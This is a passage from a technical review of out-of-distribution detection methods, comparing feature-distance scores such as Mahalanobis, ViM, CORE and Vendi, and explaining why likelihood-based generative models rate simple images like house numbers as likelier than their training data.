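Plain Mahalanobis distance works less well on near-OOD inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, splitting the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In the 120 directions where features varied most within classes, CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions the two sets had similar distances, but these directions still contributed much of the total.

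Useless directions make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect because they add noise to the distance. If the features are normally distributed, each direction adds 1 on average to a familiar input's squared distance, with a variance of 2. Over 600 directions, the total averages 600 with a standard deviation of about 35. An anomaly that adds 20 in the few useful directions is hard to notice against that variation.

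Relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of this noise. The method fits one more normal distribution to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance to that distribution from the squared distance to each class. In directions where the class means coincide, the class distributions and the overall one are nearly the same, so their contributions to the two distances cancel.

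In the two-feature example, the overall distribution has mean (2, 0). Its variance is 5 on the first feature and 0.01 on the second. The 5 is the variance of 1 within each class plus 4 from the gap between the classes.

| Input | Top probability | Squared distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9997 | 100 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

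A threshold that accepts 95% of training inputs would lie at a relative distance of about 2.6, so both results change. The relative distance flags (2, 0) and scores (0, 1) as no more unusual than a class mean, in agreement with confidence. Subtraction therefore helps when anomalies differ from the training data in the same directions as the classes differ from one another, but it hides anomalies that are unusual only in directions where the classes do not differ.

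On the CIFAR-100 network, replacing the plain distance with the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The top softmax probability already reached 0.80, so most of the gain only brought the distance level with softmax. The improvement was larger on a genomics benchmark, from 0.53 to 0.69, where softmax reached 0.67. On that benchmark, the AUROC of the plain distance had fallen from 0.66 to 0.53 between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

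The network's training can matter more than the choice between the plain and relative distances. Ren and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Without further training, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.67 and the relative one 0.80. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.94 and 0.93. They conjecture that fine-tuning had made most of the features discriminative, which left little for the subtraction to remove.

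*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance performs poorly on near OOD. It proposes adjusting the covariance matrix, which improved both the plain and the relative distance in tests with a ResNet-18.

### Nearest neighbours and leftover directions

Describing a class by its mean and covariance assumes that its features form an egg-shaped cloud, but real features may have other shapes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assuming any shape. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores a new input by the negative distance to its k-th closest training vector. With k above 1, a single stray training image near the input cannot make it look familiar.

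The method makes no assumption about the distribution, but it depends on the metric. Euclidean distance weights every direction equally, whether or not the training features vary along it. Scaling each vector to length 1 also discards its original length, so (2, 0) and (4, 0) both become (1, 0).

Nearest-neighbour detection can also need many stored examples. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested it on the features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.78 with all the training images but 0.45, worse than guessing, with 1% of them. They blame hubness, a high-dimensional effect in which a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many others, so unfamiliar inputs can seem close to the training data.

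A method called ViM measures the part of an image's features that lies outside the directions training images normally use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) had noticed that some out-of-distribution images are easy to identify from the features but hard to identify from the logits, and others the reverse, so they combined both sources in one score.

*In or Out?* (2023) describes how ViM calculates its score. ViM shifts the features to a suitable origin and finds the directions in which the training features extend furthest, which together form the principal space. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this space is its residual. ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α to get an extra logit for an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. It sets α so that, over the training data, the average of this virtual logit equals the average of the largest real logit. Softmax then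 gives the virtual class a probability, and a high probability marks the input as OOD.

Suppose the largest logit averages 6 on the training data and the residual length averages 2, so α is 3. An input with logits (5, 1, 0) and a residual of length 1 has a virtual logit of 3, and the unfamiliar class receives a probability of 12%. With the same real logits but a residual of length 3, the virtual logit would be 9 and the probability 98%.

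Despite its softmax step, ViM ranks inputs by a weighted sum of a confidence score and a feature score. The probability of the virtual class depends only on the virtual logit minus the energy score, so ViM gives the same ranking as the energy score minus α times the length of the residual. The training data determine the weight α.

### What the distances assume

All these methods choose a measure of distance without seeing any anomaly, then assume that unfamiliar inputs will have features far from the training features by that measure. This assumption can fail even if the features contain enough information to identify unfamiliar inputs. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that realistic near-OOD inputs may lie between the directions of the known classes, much as (2, 0) lies between the two class means. They therefore mix the features of different classes during training and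 teach the network to give these mixtures shorter feature vectors.

Li and colleagues object more broadly that distance in feature space measures whether an input produces atypical features, which may not indicate whether the input came from another distribution. They distinguish two causes of error that call for different remedies.

The network may never have learned the feature that distinguishes an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified new images of them with 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and four legs may be enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes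 a cat from a dog.

A different distance measure would help little if the features really coincide. Training on more classes could help, since a network that separates cats from foxes and wolves must learn finer distinctions. However, Li and colleagues also show overlapping features for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their experiments use features from the layer just before the logits, so features from an earlier layer might still differ between dogs and cats.

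Alternatively, the network may have learned the right features but irrelevant ones may obscure them. Ren and colleagues described this problem, and Li and colleagues measured its effect on ImageNet. They pooled the familiar and OOD features and found the principal components, the directions in which the pooled features vary most. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. No real detector could do this, because it requires OOD examples in advance. Across two ResNets and two vision transformers, the selection raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

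The best components for detecting one kind of anomaly were not the best for another. On the smaller transformer, the top 32 components computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. Someone who knew which anomalies to expect could choose components accordingly, but no single choice suited all three kinds of anomaly.

Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only the training data. In the same study, both helped the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD. For the vision transformers, they did little better than plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse, and both did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance computed on the selected components. The cancellation in the two-feature example suggests why this approach cannot always work. Any rule that discounts a direction because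 it looks unimportant in the training data will miss the anomalies that differ in that direction.

### How much error is irreducible?

Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes with a test they call an oracle. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the features to distinguish familiar images from OOD ones, then tested it on new images of both kinds. The oracle, unlike an ordinary detector, learns from labelled anomalies. If it still reaches an AUROC of only 0.90, they attribute the 0.10 shortfall from a perfect score to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible, because they think no feature-based method could remove it.

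They used the same test to check whether larger networks solve the problem. The largest of the 12 models they compared was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the internet-trained transformer from their tests of confidence. Using its features, the oracle still ranked more than 5% of pairs of a familiar image and an ImageNet-OOD image in the wrong order. This error rate is one minus the AUROC, not the share of OOD images that are undetectable.

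The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only weight the features and add them up, so its failure doesn't prove that the features of the two groups are indistinguishable. In the two-feature example, suppose all anomalies fall around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature. Familiar inputs lie symmetrically on both sides of them, so every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, and the oracle would indicate the worst possible overlap. Plain Mahalanobis distance, which is not linear, would reach about 0.9, and a detector that measured the distance from 2 along the first feature would reach about 0.99.

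Li and colleagues compared the linear oracle with the best of six scores on each model: plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and ViM. The oracle consistently outperformed the best score, and selecting components using knowledge of the anomalies closed much of the gap. So on these benchmarks the features contain useful information that the scores don't capture, and a non-linear oracle might find more. The linear oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly as networks grew.

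Li and colleagues also studied the effect of training across 54 models, this time using the maximum softmax probability. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately generally detected OOD images better, but above roughly 75% accuracy the relationship was looser and the pre-training data mattered more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. The ImageNet-OOD images come from that collection, so these networks had already learned from the classes used as unfamiliar before they were fine-tuned on the 1,000 familiar ones. The results support broad pre-training as a practical measure, but they are weak evidence about classes that are new to the network.

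### Does combining features and logits help?

Confidence and distance fail on different inputs in the two-feature example, which suggests using both. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability. On textures, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks. On ImageNet-OOD and the wildlife photographs, it had no clear advantage, and ViM did not consistently beat the separate scores either. Li and colleagues add that no combination can help when familiar and OOD features coincide. The logits are computed from the features, so they coincide too.

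Two methods published in 2026 have more consistent reported gains. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that ordinary hybrids mix their two signals before measuring them, so their method, CORE, splits the feature vector into two perpendicular parts. One part lies along the weight vector of the predicted class and determines that class's logit, apart from any constant. The other part, the residual, has no effect on that logit.

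Suppose the predicted class has the weight vector (1, 0). The feature vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both give it a logit of 3, with residuals of (0, 4) and (0, −4). If the residuals of training images in this class usually point in the direction (0, 1), only the first input fits. CORE measures this fit as the cosine between the input's residual and the predicted class's average residual direction, which is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. It then standardizes the cosine and the energy score using their means and standard deviations on training data, and adds them.

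CORE had the highest average AUROC of 17 methods, at 0.849, across five combinations of network and training dataset, each tested on eight OOD datasets. It ranked first in three of the five combinations. MDS++, a form of Mahalanobis distance that first scales the features to length 1, had the second-highest average, at 0.836.

Comparing CORE with its own parts is a better test of whether combining signals helps. The energy score alone averaged 0.806 and the residual score alone 0.813, and their sum did better than either in all five settings. This contradicts any general claim that hybrids do not help. Both studies used the textures and the wildlife photographs, but CORE's feature score differs from those in the hybrids that Li and colleagues tested, so both sets of results can be correct.

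Yang, Kim and Bahk's explanation is less well supported than their results. They argue that the two signals fail almost independently because the two parts of the vector are perpendicular. Perpendicularity alone does not guarantee independence, and the energy score also uses the logits of the other classes, which can depend on the residual. The measured correlation between the signals was weak but not zero, at 0.30 in one setting and 0.40 in another. Yang, Kim and Bahk also describe the sum as flagging an input if either signal is anomalous, but a confidence two standard deviations above average exactly offsets a residual score two standard deviations below it.

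CORE is least reliable on unfamiliar classes that closely resemble familiar ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, CORE's AUROC was 0.774, below the 0.792 of the energy score alone. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that the residuals of such inputs can point in the same direction as those of the known class. The dogs that the three-class network classified as cats would probably cause the same problem.

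*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) uses diversity instead of distance to measure how novel an input is. It measures diversity with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a collection. The score is 1 if all the feature vectors point the same way, and 2 if they divide equally between two perpendicular directions. The more a new input would raise a class's score if added to it, the more novel the input is.

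To keep the calculation fast, Pasarkar and Dieng describe each class by its main direction and the strength of that direction. The novelty of an input for a given class then depends only on the squared cosine between its features and the main direction, so in practice the method is closer to measuring an angle to each class than its description in terms of diversity suggests. The method is a hybrid of features and softmax outputs, because it weights the novelty for the most probable classes by a power of their softmax probabilities. It can also subtract the novelty for the whole dataset, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a shared background.

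Vendi Novelty Scores averaged an AUROC of 0.885 and an FPR@95 of 39% across three ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The strongest of the 11 main methods it was compared with, relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1, averaged 0.868 and 45%. That method took 65 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.8 for Vendi Novelty Scores. Vendi Novelty Scores kept its accuracy when it used only 1% of the training images.

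Pasarkar and Dieng also added similar probability weights to the competing relative Mahalanobis method. Its average AUROC on the three ImageNet networks rose from 0.868 to 0.883, almost level with their own method. This suggests that most of their method's improvement on ImageNet comes from combining features with class probabilities, and little from measuring diversity. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same weights slightly lowered the competitor's AUROC.

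Pasarkar and Dieng chose their method's settings using images of random noise instead of real anomalies, and they caution that noise may not represent what a deployed system encounters. Near-OOD inputs also remained difficult to detect. On SSB-Hard, one of the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, Vendi Novelty Scores had the lowest FPR@95 in the main comparison, at 76%.

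## Why do models of the data rate some unfamiliar inputs as likelier than familiar ones?

Unlike a classifier, a density model is trained on images without labels, so its training does not push it to discard details that do not help separate the known classes. The simplest detector of this kind flags a new image if the model assigns it a density below a threshold, which is set so that 95% of held-out familiar images pass.

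A rule that flags low-density inputs as unfamiliar can fail, because several kinds of model give images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs of animals and vehicles they were trained on. The rule looks safe because the total probability over all possible images must be 1. When training raises the density of the training images, the density must fall elsewhere, presumably on images that look different.

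### How the models compute a density

Four kinds of neural network can give an exact or approximate density for images. Training adjusts their weights to raise the average log density of the training images, or a bound on it.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN puts the pixel values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each one from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

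p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each step the network gives a probability to every possible brightness level, usually 256. After a long run of black pixels, it might give black a probability of 0.9. If the next pixel is black, the product of the probabilities hardly shrinks, but a white pixel might divide it by a thousand.

A normalizing flow converts an image x into a latent vector z = f(x) with the same number of values, using a transformation that can also run backwards. Training shapes f so that the latent vectors of training images roughly follow a standard normal distribution, whose density is p_Z. The density of an image then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

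log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last part, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and f(x) = 10x, f maps an interval of width 0.1 to a latent interval of width 1, so the density of an input is ten times the density of its latent value. To generate an image, one draws a random z and runs f backwards. RealNVP and Glow are well-known flows.

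A variational autoencoder (VAE) also uses a latent vector, usually a much shorter one. Its decoder network gives a distribution over images for each z. The density of an image is an average over every z that could have produced it, which is too expensive to compute exactly. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) of plausible latent vectors for the image, and this gives a lower bound:

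log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average of log p(x|z) over the proposed vectors, and it is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Here it lowers the bound if the image needs latent vectors that are unusual under p(z), the distribution the model draws z from when generating images.

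A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise added to images at many levels. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The squared prediction errors, summed over the noise levels with suitable weights, give an upper bound on −log p(x) up to a constant, so an image that the model denoises accurately receives a high estimated likelihood. One can also rewrite the generating process as a continuous flow and compute the density by a change of variables.

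Researchers usually report these densities in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A model that gave all 256 brightness levels the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension. A lower score means a higher likelihood, and each one-bit drop doubles the probability per value on average. Flows work with continuous values, so researchers add a little random noise to the whole-number brightness levels during training, which makes the densities behave more like probabilities.

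### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They computed the likelihood of images from other collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

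| Glow trained on | New images from the same source | Unfamiliar images | The same unfamiliar images under a Glow trained on their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, so their densities differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴. The last column shows that the CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on any house numbers, came within a third of a bit per value of a model trained only on house numbers.

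The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the unfamiliar sets, so a few extreme images did not cause these averages. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with RealNVP, PixelCNN and a VAE. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned slightly higher likelihoods to both CIFAR collections than to ImageNet's own images, and far higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

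The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD set, the likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.063, so the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs containing one image from each dataset. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.987. The corresponding figures for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST were 0.073 and 1.000. Flagging images with unusually high likelihoods instead would therefore fix detection in one direction but ruin it in the other.

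### Less variation, higher density

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to simple statistics of the pixels. They approximated the log density by a quadratic curve around a central image x₀ and assumed that x₀ was the average image of both collections. The gap in average log density between an OOD source q and the training source p* is then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

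where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two sources, ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log density bends at x₀, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the log density curves downwards from x₀, a source that varies less around x₀ has the higher average.

The narrow normal distribution from the start of the report shows this in one dimension. If the model is a standard normal distribution, its log density at x is c − x²/2, where c is a constant. The log density averages c − 0.5 over inputs from the training source, which has variance 1. It averages c − 0.005, which is higher, over inputs from a source with the same mean and a variance of 0.01, although the model was not trained on them.

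Pixel values vary less in the house-number images of SVHN than in CIFAR-10 images. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the variances summed over all pixel positions are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. Nalisnick and colleagues put these figures into the formula for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. The curvature is then negative for practically any weights, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whichever dataset the model was trained on. This prediction matches both the original result and the asymmetry, and the modified Glow did rate house numbers as likelier than CIFAR-10 images.

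They also tested the idea by moving every pixel value closer to mid-grey, which reduces the variance. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Completely uniform images had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

The formula is only approximate away from x₀, and it leaves out how the pixels are arranged. Scrambling the pixel positions of every CIFAR-10 photograph in the same way would not change the summed variances, so the formula would predict roughly the same likelihood. But a model that predicts pixels from their neighbours should give the scrambled images a much lower likelihood.

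### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to see how they achieve high likelihoods. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves part of the image, x_id, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, x_change:

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

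A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and latent values far from zero have a low density under the normal distribution. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where the shift nearly cancels the pixel, which requires predicting the pixel accurately from the unchanged part of the image.

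If the network can predict a pixel's brightness to within 0.1, for example, the layer can multiply the remainder by 10 and still keep it near 1. This adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log density. If the prediction is accurate to within 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100 and add 4.6.

Many coupling layers leave alternate pixels unchanged, in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, and that its scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour. The flow had learned to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works for images in general and works best on plain ones.

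Kirichenko and colleagues then stopped the layers from relying on neighbouring pixels by making each layer predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which a network trained on clothing could not predict from the visible half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens in ordinary flows.

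The latent vectors are further evidence that the flows encode appearance instead of content. When Kirichenko and colleagues averaged a digit's latent vectors over 40 samples of the added pixel noise, the digit's outline was plainly visible in the average.

If the architecture is responsible, changing it should change what the flow detects. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that compute the shift and scale, limiting how much information they can pass on, and the flow trained on clothing became better at detecting digits. Improving the likelihoods a flow assigns to new data of the kind it was trained on is a less reliable way to improve detection. Li and colleagues trained RealNVPs of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihoods on new faces detected poorly, but the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihoods kept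 improving.

Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and VAEs show the same effect without them. The more general part of the argument also applies to PixelCNN, which gives a high probability to any pixel it can predict from earlier ones. That part could also explain why Glow with a constant volume term still gives house numbers higher likelihoods, since accurate predictions would bring the latent values closer to zero, where the normal density is highest.

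### A small error in a small region

Flows can separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained some explicitly to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one. Training on one dataset alone doesn't produce this separation. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) explain why such training could fail to do so even when the model is almost perfect by the usual measures.

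Zhang and colleagues assume that the distribution CIFAR-10 was drawn from would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of house numbers under that distribution is zero, and any model that gives them a high density has made an estimation error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but it is a natural one for datasets with such different subjects.

The total error can be tiny. In their example, the training source produces a million different images, each with a probability of one in a million, and the OOD source produces 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones and spreads it evenly. Each familiar image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar one has 0.01/10,000, or exactly one in a million. Every unfamiliar image is therefore likelier than every familiar one, although the model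 would generate an unfamiliar image only once in a hundred attempts.

The effect is stronger when there are fewer unfamiliar images. If the same 1% of the probability were spread over only 100 unfamiliar images, each would be about a hundred times likelier than a familiar image, but the model would still generate an unfamiliar image only 1% of the time.

Training hardly penalises a model for giving some probability to unfamiliar images. If 1% of the probability goes to them, the average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by 0.01. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, this is about five millionths of a bit per dimension, whereas the difference between Glow's training and test images was 0.078 bits. Maximum likelihood does penalise a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a training image, so the model tends to spread its density too widely.

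The same reasoning explains why these models seldom generate the images they rate so highly. Density is probability per unit volume, so a region can have a very high density but hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. Single-colour images are an extreme case. There are about 17 million of them, and at 0.589 bits per dimension each would have a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹. Together they would have a probability of about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁵, so the CIFAR-10 model would practically never generate one. Each would be about 2⁸⁸³² times likelier than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, but the model generates photographs because there are vastly more of them.

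Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the observation that a model's typical samples may lie outside its region of highest density. Zhang and colleagues disagree with them on the separate question of whether even the true density could favour unfamiliar images in this way.

If training on familiar images leaves the density elsewhere poorly controlled, adding unfamiliar images to the training should help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to lower its density directly on OOD images, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The models could still assign high likelihood to familiar images. These families of model therefore contain good solutions that ordinary training does not find. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced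 Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. This improved detection on the problem pairs even though the likelihoods got worse.

### Entropy and dimension

Estimation error alone does not say why the mistakes favour house numbers over photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the direction with an identity. For images from any source Q, the average log-likelihood under a model is

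E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how varied and unpredictable its images are. It is the lowest average, in bits per dimension, that any model of that source could reach. The KL term is the number of extra bits per dimension from using this model instead of the ideal one. A simple source has low entropy, so its images can have a high likelihood even under a model that fits them badly.

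The Glow figures give a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new ones, so their entropy is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers, and at least 0.33 of those bits must come from using the wrong model. That is more than 1,000 extra bits per image of 3,072 values. The extra bits would have had to exceed 1.4 per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model to rate house numbers as less likely than new CIFAR-10 images, which needed 3.464 bits per dimension.

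Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that if house numbers have a higher average score than photographs, and the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of individual scores, then most house numbers score higher than most photographs. A higher average alone does not guarantee this. If μ is the gap and σ² is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a random OOD image scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². When the gap is four times σ, this lower bound is about 94%.

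They tested none of this experimentally, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for such high-dimensional data. The identity always holds when the densities exist, but it doesn't explain why the KL term, which measures the mismatch between the model and the unfamiliar data, is so small. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density and the KL term would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that nobody observes this and accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

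Kamkari and colleagues describe an image's simplicity geometrically, using its local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which the image can change slightly without leaving the set of similar images. A point on a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, because the point can move only along the curve. A house number on a plain background can change in fewer ways than a photograph of a horse in a field, so its intrinsic dimension is presumably lower.

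Their main example is a model with two clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is a flat sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster is a thin thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model gives the thread a small share δ of the total probability. The density at the centre of a cluster is proportional to its share divided by the product of its three standard deviations. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the density is about ten times higher at the thread's centre than at the sheet's, but only 1% of generated points come from the thread.

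The example also explains the asymmetry. An unfamiliar set with more dimensions than the training data would take up more volume, so if its density were high, it would hold a large share of the probability. The model would then often generate such images, but it does not.

Kamkari and colleagues turned this explanation into a detector that needs no second model. It estimates an image's intrinsic dimension from the trained model and accepts the image only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, the estimate is the number of independent directions in latent space that noticeably change the generated image. For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and collect the directions in which the network would correct it. Those corrections point back towards the set of plausible images, so the estimate is the number of remaining independent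 directions, along which the image can move and stay plausible.

As predicted, a flow trained on clothing gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods but lower intrinsic dimensions than clothing. Using thresholds on both likelihood and intrinsic dimension raised the AUROC from 0.073 to 0.951 for digits against clothing and from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose less for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10, from 0.391 to 0.655.

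These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues used the best pair for each rate, which requires OOD examples to choose. One available pair always sets the dimension threshold so low that it has no effect, so the combined detector cannot have a lower AUROC than likelihood alone. On the easy dataset pairs the two AUROCs are the same, such as 0.987 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. The separation of digits from clothing is still good evidence that the intrinsic dimension contains information that the likelihood lacks.

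### How far the explanations agree

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same failure. Networks that predict pixels from their neighbours give high densities to simple images of any subject. Training does little to correct this because simple images occupy so little volume that the misplaced probability is negligible. Variance, entropy and intrinsic dimension all measure how small that volume is. For a normal distribution, for instance, smaller variance means lower entropy.

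Kamkari and colleagues say their account complements the one by Kirichenko and colleagues. Geometry allows a region with little probability to have high density, but the architecture's inductive biases are needed to explain why house numbers fall in such a region.

Kamkari and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether poor fit causes the effect. They object that the flow also gives house numbers a higher likelihood than images it generated, so the effect does not depend on a mismatch between generated and real photographs. But the model in the example with a million images has the same property, since nearly all of its samples would be familiar images, each slightly less probable than an unfamiliar one. Kamkari and colleagues also describe a region of small volume where the model's density departs from the true one, which is an estimation error.

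The papers disagree about the true density of a house-number image under the CIFAR-10 source. Zhang and colleagues and Kamkari and colleagues assume that it is zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume in their main argument that the two sources can produce the same images, in which case entropy could mislead even a perfect model. The experiments with trained models cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

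### Do diffusion models avoid the problem?

Diffusion models generate much better images than the flows of 2018, but their likelihoods fail in the same way. Kamkari and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064, almost identical to the flow's 0.063. When the model was trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.996.

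Li and colleagues tested a larger model, the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained on ImageNet and generates images of 256 × 256 pixels. They scored each image by the model's denoising loss, so an image counted as familiar if the model could remove noise from it accurately. This score failed badly on the collection of texture photographs but worked reasonably well on the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist.

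They then added moderate amounts of noise to the images and had the model reconstruct the originals. It often restored the textures accurately, even though it had not been trained on them. A texture repeats itself, so the parts still visible through the noise may be enough to restore the rest. This would be the same weakness that Kirichenko and colleagues found in flows, but here in a model with no coupling layers. The result on wildlife photographs shows that the failure depends on the kind of unfamiliar image.

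Other detectors keep the diffusion model but replace the likelihood. Graham and colleagues add noise to an image, have the model reconstruct it and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on familiar kinds of images should restore them more faithfully than unfamiliar ones. Another score uses the length of the gradient of the log density, which measures how steeply the log density changes around the image. Goodier and Campbell combine denoising losses from different noise levels into a likelihood ratio. Kamkari and colleagues compared these detectors with their own method on the same diffusion models. The table gives the AUROC for four pairs of training and OOD data.

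| Score | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Gradient length | 0.075 | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.120 |
| Ratio of denoising losses | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.326 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
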